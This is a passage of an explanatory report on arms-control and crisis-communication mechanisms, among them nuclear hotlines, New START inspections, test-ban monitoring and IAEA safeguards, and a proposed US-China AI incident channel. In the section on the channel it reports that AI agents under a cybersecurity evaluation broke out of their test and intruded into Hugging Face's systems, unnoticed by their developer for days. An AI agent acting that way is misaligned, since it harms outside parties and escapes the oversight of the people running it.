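Advance notice of a rocket launch has to reach the radar crews who will detect it. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm in Russia, and officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to order a nuclear launch. Norway had told the Russian government about the rocket weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

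The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies has had one clear failure and one apparent success in recent years. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan complained that Indian officers had not used the hotline to warn it, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. In May 2025, after four days of fighting, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart and they agreed to a ceasefire. However, both governments were also under foreign pressure to accept one, and they might have found another way to arrange it.

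### Incidents at sea before and after 1972

There are incident counts for the incidents-at-sea agreement but not for the hotline. The figures usually quoted come from US Navy officials, who put dangerous incidents with Soviet forces at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in a twelve-month period in 1982 and 1983, a fall of roughly 60%.

Other changes over those years may explain some of the fall in incidents. Relations between the two governments were improving when they signed, so commanders may have been under orders to behave better anyway. The Vietnam War ended, and with it a large US naval presence in Asian waters. The US fleet also shrank, from more than 900 ships in 1968 to between 500 and 600 in the early 1980s. If incidents were proportional to the number of American ships, they would have dropped from a hundred a year to about 60, which is around two-thirds of the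 actual fall. Officers also choose what to report as an incident, so a change in reporting habits could change the count even if nothing changed at sea.

Other evidence favours the agreement. The Soviet navy was spending more time far from its home ports, which should have produced more encounters. Relations were also bad again when the lower count was recorded, after the invasion of Afghanistan, so general goodwill cannot explain it. The rules were specific enough for a captain to know whether he was breaking them, and the yearly meetings let naval officers settle complaints privately, without a diplomatic quarrel. Britain thought well enough of the agreement to sign its own version with the Soviet Union in 1986.

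The agreement did not settle political disputes. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two US ships off Crimea, though each side knew what the other was doing. Washington claimed a right of passage there that Moscow denied.

The agreement probably prevented some collisions. It is much harder to say how many of those could have led to fighting, let alone nuclear war, since the two navies' repeated collisions before 1972 had led to neither.

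### Calls that nobody answered

In 1998, China and the United States agreed to a hotline between their presidents, and their defence ministries set up regular talks on safety at sea. Neither arrangement helped much on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 landed on Hainan, where China held them for 11 days. For hours after the collision, the US ambassador and military commanders could not get a senior Chinese official to take or return a call.

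On 4 February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart immediately afterwards. China refused, and its defence ministry said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already suspended several military channels the previous August to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. North Korea has also stopped answering its lines to South Korea several times to show displeasure.

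It can be rational for a government to leave a hotline call unanswered, because a rival that expects an answer may take more risks. Suppose a country is considering sending a patrol aircraft close to a rival's coast. The patrol is worth 1 unit to it and has a 2% chance of causing a collision. If the rival will answer the phone, a collision does 40 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.8 and the country sends the patrol. If the rival will not answer, the collision may grow into a crisis that does 80 units of harm. The expected harm is then 1.6, and the country cancels the patrol. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a complaint Chinese officials have often made, that safety arrangements make it more comfortable for US forces to operate where China does not want them, and a government that thinks this way will treat answering a call as a concession.

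The tactic works only if the other side backs off. US patrols continued, and the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. If the patrols continue and hotline calls still go unanswered, a collision would do more harm to both countries.

A less calculating explanation for some of the silence is that Chinese officers generally can't discuss a crisis with a foreign government until the party leadership has decided what to say, which takes time. An American caller can't easily tell whether an official is deliberately refusing to talk or waiting for instructions. Regular contact between the people who would have to talk may help with this, but not with a refusal ordered from above. The military channels resumed after a summit in November 2023, but nobody will know whether China would now take an urgent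 call until one is needed. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the naval safety talks took place in Shanghai later that month.

### CATALINK

Nearly all existing hotlines connect two governments. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, most of which have no dedicated line. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, has proposed CATALINK, a network that would connect all nine and is the kind of system the 2024 survey asked about. Leaders would exchange short text messages on simple devices built only for that purpose. The messages would pass from relay to relay over radio and other links, taking whatever route still worked, so that the network could survive losing the internet or many of its own parts.

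Rival governments have reason to distrust equipment that someone else designed. The proposal therefore calls for open hardware and software, which each state's engineers could inspect for hidden flaws. Keeping the device simple also helps, because there is less to inspect.

Linking several leaders at once could help in a crisis with more than two participants, such as a war between India and Pakistan in which China and the United States were both trying to mediate. Leaders would also not have to rely on a third government to relay messages accurately. But no nuclear-armed state has publicly committed to joining, and membership would be awkward for Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The network is designed to withstand line failures, but the telephones worked in 2001 and 2023, so a sturdier network would have helped only if membership had also made the people expected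 to answer more likely to do so.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to extend the hotline idea to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out US export controls on chips, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The next day Bessent announced that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him as saying that they still had to discuss protocols and agree on the leading dangers, with uncontrollable agents and hackers outside any government as possible examples.

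Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the White House later that week. The two governments have since described it differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials have continued to call it an AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry presented the September meeting as part of regular trade consultations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), an account of the ministry's briefing, does not mention an incident line. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), welcomed further exchanges but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

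Bessent gave the fullest American description in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group in New York; the Treasury released the text. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to establish a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their models. News reports differed slightly on the channel's progress, but by both accounts it was not yet in service. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the governments were establishing it, while The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that they had agreed to do so.

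By late November, the two governments had held one session of the dialogue, during the September trade talks. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the next session and said that officials were preparing it through the same trade mechanism. Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent singled out an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This extends a 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced that the incident channel was working.

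### Testing the channel on the Hugging Face attack

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. An incident in July 2026 illustrates these gaps. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

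Hugging Face is based in New York, so the US government did not need to warn the Chinese government. Suppose instead that the servers had belonged to a company in Shanghai and everything else had happened on the same dates.

It is unclear whether this would have counted as a serious incident. Nobody died and no military system was involved, so it would fall far short of the 1971 threshold, which was a risk of nuclear war. Bessent's mention of uncontrollable agents suggests that he would want to include it. A rule covering every intrusion by an AI agent could flood the channel with minor cases, while one limited to events that might start a war would miss most of what companies have disclosed so far. The incidents-at-sea agreement avoided this problem by naming particular acts, such as aiming a gun at a ship. An AI version might cover any case in which an agent leaves its test environment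 and enters a computer system in the other country, regardless of the damage.

Who answers matters because the victim may know about an attack before the country it came from does. In the imagined case, Chinese officials could have traced the intrusion to American computers a week before OpenAI recognised its own agents. They would want to ask whether the US government was behind it. On 14 July an American official could truthfully have replied that the government knew of no such operation, and six days later would have had to explain that a US company was responsible. The first answer might look like a lie to Beijing. The person answering would need the authority to say "we don't know yet", and quick access to the AI companies and the intelligence agencies. The Treasury and China's commerce ministry run trade negotiations, and neither government has published anything that gives them a duty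 office like the risk reduction centres.

Washington could not have sent any warning until OpenAI told it what had happened, so a channel between governments depends on each government requiring its own firms to report incidents. After the attack, Bessent said that responsibility lay with OpenAI's management. That does not settle how soon a company must tell its government, or whether the government may then share the details with a rival. Companies would have reason to object to such sharing, since a useful warning might describe how the agents got in, which could help someone else repeat the attack.

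Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the US election. Russia denied involvement, and there is little sign that the message changed its behaviour. Accidents are easier to handle than deliberate operations because the government responsible usually wants the other side to believe the truth, but it still has to persuade a suspicious rival that the attack was an accident.

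### Whether relations allow anything more

A sceptic can argue that the incident channel is about as much as the two countries will accept. It requires neither to slow down, admit inspectors or give up any technology. At the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the meeting produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, and that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chips. The AI dialogue is part of that ministry's trade talks. China could cut the incident channel over a chip rule, as it cut military channels in 2022 over a visit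 to Taiwan.

Others want to use the opening. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the law scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is consistent with that proposal, and both governments say publicly that they want AI to stay under human control. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence against the sceptics. Better evidence would be a named office on each side, a written list of reportable events and regular test messages of the kind that hotline operators have exchanged every hour since 1963.

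The first hotline also looked like a small concession when Washington and Moscow agreed to it. Less than seven weeks later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline probably did not cause the treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis had made both governments more willing to deal with each other.

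## Treaty limits with inspections: New START and the test ban

Unlike a hotline, an arms control treaty limits both sides' arsenals, so each government needs a way to check that the other is complying, which negotiators call verification. From February 2011 until 5 February 2026, New START (the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) limited the strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, which are the long-range weapons each could use to strike the other's homeland.

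### What New START limited

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists the ceilings, which applied to each country from February 2018:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

A launcher is a silo, a submarine tube or a truck that fires a missile. The third ceiling stopped either country from keeping hundreds of empty launchers that it could quickly load with missiles.

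The treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Both air forces normally keep bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. SIPRI can therefore estimate that each country has more than 1,750 warheads at operational bases without implying a violation. The treaty did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons, and Russia has many more short-range weapons than the United States.

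### How each side checked the other

The two governments regularly exchanged a database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, and notified each other when the entries changed. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, so an inspection could reveal a discrepancy if a missile had no identifier or had one listed at another base.

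Each country could also make 18 inspections a year at short notice. Ten of these, called Type One, took place at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, Type Two, were for sites such as storage depots that held only non-deployed ones. A Type One inspection of a missile base went roughly like this:

1. The visiting government gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without saying where it wanted to go.
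2. The team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport and named a base. The host then had to stop moving missiles there and take the team to the base within about a day.
3. Officers at the base told the inspectors which missiles were there and how many warheads each one carried.
4. The inspectors chose one missile.
5. The host's crew exposed the front of the missile, with a cover over each re-entry vehicle. This is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere, and each cone holds only one warhead.
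6. The inspectors counted the covered cones and compared the total with the declared number. If the host claimed that an object was not a warhead, they could check it with a radiation detector.
7. Both sides signed a report. Any dispute they could not settle went to a joint commission of diplomats and officers.

The covers hid details that might reveal a warhead's design, but inspectors could still count the warheads. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* reports that the negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape.

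### The odds of catching a cheat

Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 20 of them. The chance that a randomly chosen missile has no extra warheads is 380/400, or 0.95. The chance that ten random inspections find no violation is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that they find at least one is about 40%. Thirty inspections, which would take three years, raise that chance to 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

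The odds depend heavily on the size of the violation. The second column below assumes two extra warheads per missile.

| Missiles with extra warheads, out of 400 | Extra warheads | Caught in 10 inspections | Caught in 30 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 40 | 40% | 79% |
| 100 | 200 | 94% | more than 99.9% |

Inspectors would probably miss a few extra warheads for years, but adding eight to the 1,550 the treaty allows would hardly change what Russia or the United States could do in a war. A violation large enough to matter would be hard to hide for even one year.

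The real odds could be worse, since the ten visits also had to cover submarine and bomber bases. They could also be better, because inspectors could go where satellite pictures had made analysts suspicious instead of choosing at random. The calculation doesn't cover missiles hidden away from the declared bases, which only satellites, serial numbers and spies could reveal.

### From full inspection to none

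The two countries carried out 328 inspections and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications. Both announced that they had met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors back in, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, his conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks include France and Britain. Russia also stopped sending the treaty's data and notifications, and the United States stopped sending its own in response.

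US officials found that Russia was violating its duty to allow inspections and share data, but did not accuse it of a large build-up. In their report for 2024, they used satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors, to conclude that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have gone slightly over it at times. This supports both sides of the argument about whether inspections are necessary, because US intelligence could apparently rule out a large violation of the limit without them but couldn't tell whether a small one had happened. By the arithmetic above, ten inspections a year might well have missed a small one too.

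New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

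Neither government now publishes its count of deployed warheads, so outsiders can't verify that Lavrov's promise has held, though they can estimate how quickly the numbers could rise. The table gives the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of the warheads each side could add from its reserves.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400, probably over several years | about 400 |
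| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500, over many months | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | up to 800, the first within days or weeks | hundreds |

### The longer fall, and the inspectors at the factory gate

New START came late in the long fall in warheads since 1986, most of which took place in the 1990s.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first treaty of that period to abolish a whole class of weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, the Americans at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory had built the banned SS-20 missile and still built the permitted SS-25, which was similar enough that an SS-20 might be passed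 off as one. The American inspectors watched the gate day and night, measured vehicles large enough to hold a missile, and could X-ray the missile canisters that came out.

INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen that missile even if they had stayed, because a different factory designed it. Permanent monitoring can be very reliable at one factory gate and still give no information about the rest of the country. The missile Russia fired at Dnipro in 2024 was also of a type the treaty would have banned.

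START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 strategic warheads, counted under more generous rules than New START's. Good Authority's *Good to Know* credits it with removing roughly 80% of the strategic nuclear weapons then in existence. START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, the kind that most tempts a leader to fire early, but it never took effect.

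### Do treaties cause restraint?

That 80% figure counts everything that happened while the treaty was in force as an effect of the treaty. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against this reasoning in 1996, arguing that governments mostly sign agreements that require little beyond what they would have done anyway, in which case good compliance shows only that the terms were easy to meet.

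Much of the record fits their argument. When New START took effect, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, so it was already under both limits. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The United States also cut its total stockpile by about half between 2001 and 2009, although the treaties then in force limited only deployed strategic weapons.

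But New START did change some things. The United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads in 2011 and 1,420 in September 2022, and its deployed missiles and bombers fell from 882 to 659. To comply, the US Navy disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to start reopening them after 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after the treaty was due to expire. This is good evidence that the limit constrained the United States, since it paid to undo the change as soon as it could. The limit seems to have constrained Russia later. The Federation of American Scientists reports that several types of Russian missile are thought to carry fewer warheads than they could, to stay within the limit.

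Inspections may also indirectly encourage restraint. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections, the range of intelligence agencies' estimates of Russian forces would widen. US commanders would then plan for the top of the range and ask for more weapons. Russian commanders presumably reason in the same way.

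The end of the Cold War probably caused most of the fall, with the treaties making it more orderly and harder to reverse. That is a benefit, but it doesn't necessarily make war less likely. Some critics in Congress thought New START did harm. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called its extension "naive" and argued that an unenforceable agreement only undermines US security. The experts surveyed in 2024 were more hopeful about a successor treaty.

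### The objection that China is missing

The Trump administration's main objection to renewing the old limits is that they would bind the United States and Russia while China builds freely. By some projections, Chinese forces could match American ones by 2035. Negotiators set the limit of 1,550 warheads when China's arsenal was small and only Russia's was comparable to America's. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States now needs to put somewhat more warheads on its existing missiles to cover more targets in China. The administration also complains about Russia's numerical lead in short-range weapons, which Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called an "intolerable disadvantage".

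China replies that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. The United States and Russia hold 83% of the world's usable warheads, and China about 6%. Russia says that if China has to join, France and Britain, America's nuclear-armed allies, should too. Their combined arsenals are not far short of China's, and they refuse for the same reason China does. Insisting that all five countries join could therefore prevent any agreement.

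The objection also leaves open how Russia would respond. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doubts that the United States could add warheads without Russia and China doing the same, which would cancel any advantage. Whether she is right depends on how closely the three governments watch and copy one another. China expanded its arsenal while American and Russian numbers were capped, so the caps did not restrain it, but it might still respond to an American build-up.

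### Three leaders in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They repeated an old pledge that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The next day, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the meeting a possible starting point but said there were no grounds to expect negotiations soon, with or without China.

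In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. However, Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard for him. China may still be setting the condition in private.

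In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), director Daryl Kimball calls the summit a missed opportunity. He proposes that the three countries, along with France and Britain, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. The freeze would avoid arguments about who must cut first, but it would also preserve the American and Russian lead, so China has little reason to accept it.

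Checking the freeze would be hard too, because none of these governments is likely to admit the others' inspectors soon. One proposal is for states to cooperate so that satellites can count silos, missile trucks and bombers. This could work well for launchers, but satellites can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the promise not to add warheads would be the hardest part to verify.

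### The test ban, a treaty not in force

Unlike New START, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but most of its monitoring network is running. It opened for signature in September 1996, and 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It can take effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The ninth, Russia, withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

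The treaty's organisation in Vienna has nonetheless built more than 90% of a planned 337 monitoring facilities. Most of the stations detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Shock waves show where and when something exploded, and radioactive gas, if any leaks out, can show that the explosion was nuclear.

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from 2006 to 2017. The first was the hardest to detect because its explosive force was less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT and the network was only partly built. More than 20 stations still picked up the tremor, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada found traces of radioactive xenon that matched a release from North Korea. This is strong evidence that the network can detect a test of that size. However, the network did not stop North Korea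 from testing, and North Korea announced the tests itself.

The network cannot reliably identify very small explosions. In February 2026 US officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) quotes the response of Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation. The network had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart that day, but they were far below the level at which it can reliably identify explosions. That level is about 500 tonnes of TNT, a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd said the data could not establish the cause of the tremors.

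An on-site inspection might have helped settle whether China carried out a hidden nuclear test, as alleged, but the treaty permits inspections only once it is in force. China denies the accusation. American and Chinese officials discussed it quietly during 2026 but announced no result. On 30 September, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (2026) set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests. According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the experiment imitated the kind of test China is accused of hiding.

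Without a treaty in force, countries refrain from nuclear testing only under voluntary moratoriums. The United States last tested in 1992, and no country has openly tested since North Korea in 2017. In October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Later statements by senior officials, they add, did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it was keeping its own moratorium but would respond if the United States tested, Interfax reported. Floyd told Kommersant that a test by any major power could set off a domino effect.

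Russia still runs its 32 certified monitoring facilities, even though it has withdrawn its ratification of the test ban treaty. New START's inspections depended on two governments, and either could end them by refusing entry. The test-ban network sends its data to every member state, so it would keep working if one country left, though without that country's stations.

Self-interest may sustain the testing moratorium as much as the treaty does. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, and American laboratories use the old results to check their computer simulations. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that specialists expect new tests would give America's rivals a chance to catch up.

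## International inspection of nuclear material: IAEA safeguards

New START limited existing nuclear arsenals, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was written to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. NPT inspectors therefore look for missing uranium and plutonium instead of counting warheads. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in the United Nations system. People who propose an international inspectorate for AI often use the IAEA as a model.

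### A bargain between unequal parties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* describes a bargain in which these five would work towards disarmament and help other members with peaceful nuclear technology, and the other members would never seek nuclear weapons. Many of the others complained from the start that this was unfair, and Argentina's diplomats called it "the disarmament of the disarmed".

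About 190 states now belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. A member may leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states open only the civil plants they choose to offer, and nobody checks whether they are disarming in return.

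*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's official aim as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful activities". Diversion means taking declared material for use in weapons. Inspectors can't physically prevent diversion, so the system relies on the fear of being caught and on other governments acting once inspectors detect it.

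### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or more.

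The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the corresponding goals for how quickly inspectors should notice a loss.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
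| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | the same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Critics think both sets of numbers are too lax. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some specialists argue that a modern design needs much less. A state that diverted plutonium metal could also finish making the bomb parts before the month ended. But the conversion times are for a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs. That work would give inspectors and intelligence agencies other chances to notice.

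### The accounts of a plutonium plant

At most reactors, inspectors can count. Fuel comes in large numbered assemblies, and a missing one leaves a gap. Counting is impossible at a reprocessing plant, where workers chop up used fuel and dissolve it in acid to extract the plutonium. Inspectors there depend on measurements, which they put into a material balance equation:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

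Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 300 kg left. If the year-end measurement finds 260 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for, which is five significant quantities. Somebody may have stolen it, or the measurements may be slightly off.

The example's receipts of 8,000 kg of plutonium are realistic for a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, because about 1% of used fuel is plutonium. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% at such plants, which here is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A 40 kg gap would therefore be within the expected error.

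The agency has traditionally accepted a false alarm in 5% of cases. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kg, the alarm threshold must be 1.645 × 80 kg, or about 132 kg. For a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, the true loss must be another 132 kg above that threshold, or about 263 kg in total (3.29 × 80 kg).

| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm from the accounts |
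|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | about 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | about 33 | 95% |

A thief who took enough for one bomb would therefore barely raise the chance of an alarm. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990 and calculated a figure of 246 kg for Rokkasho, using a slightly lower throughput. Fifteen years later, Lyman found that the expected error was still 1% and that the IAEA had dropped its official measure of what accounting could detect.

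Balancing the accounts more often makes smaller losses detectable. The same plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and over that period the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect from the accounts falls to about 5 kg. But emptying the equipment and measuring everything takes about a week, so a plant that did this every week would never run. Operators can instead estimate the plutonium inside the working equipment, which is less accurate. Even with weekly balances, a thief could take 150 grams a week and have 8 kg in about a year.

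Real plants have had discrepancies of this size. By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan, apparently because powder had stuck to the inside of the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing the equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kg. At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the leak went unnoticed for eight months. Accounting staff found the problem before the plant's safety instruments detected it. Lyman reports no evidence of theft in either case, but delays this long could have concealed one.

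Few countries are affected, because Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that has built a commercial-scale reprocessing plant. Japan is among the countries least likely to divert plutonium, though Lyman worries about thieves and terrorists as well as governments.

### What seals, cameras and samples add

Anyone who takes 8 kg of plutonium must get it out of the building, so inspectors install tamper-resistant cameras along the routes out and put seals on containers and doors that show if anyone has opened them. If every seal is intact and the footage shows nothing unusual, a 40 kg gap between the recorded and measured amounts is probably a measurement error. Cameras work as well at large plants as at small ones, even though a 1% measurement error represents more plutonium at a large plant.

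Suppose, for illustration, that the cameras and seals have an 80% chance of exposing a removal of 8 kg (the IAEA publishes no figure). Adding the accounts, with their 6% chance of an alarm, would raise the total chance of detection to about 81%. At a plant this large, almost all the protection against a small theft would come from the cameras and seals.

A camera can't measure how much plutonium is in a flask, and a government that controls the building can cut the power or move material by a route the cameras don't cover. The IAEA's glossary lists other tricks inspectors must expect, such as dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection. According to Lyman, the people who designed the inspection system at Rokkasho said the most important factor in its success was full cooperation from the plant and the government. The governments that worry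 inspectors most are unlikely to cooperate fully.

Environmental sampling is harder to evade. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories examine the cloths for particles too small to see. Handling uranium releases these particles, and their composition shows how highly the uranium was enriched. In January 2023, samples from Iran's underground plant at Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60%. Iran blamed an accidental fluctuation. Samples can show what kind of work took place in a room, but not how much material it produced.

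If the agency decides that a government hasn't given it enough information, it may request a "special inspection" of places that routine inspections don't cover. It has only once made this request of an unwilling government, North Korea's.

### From Iraq's secret plants to the Additional Protocol

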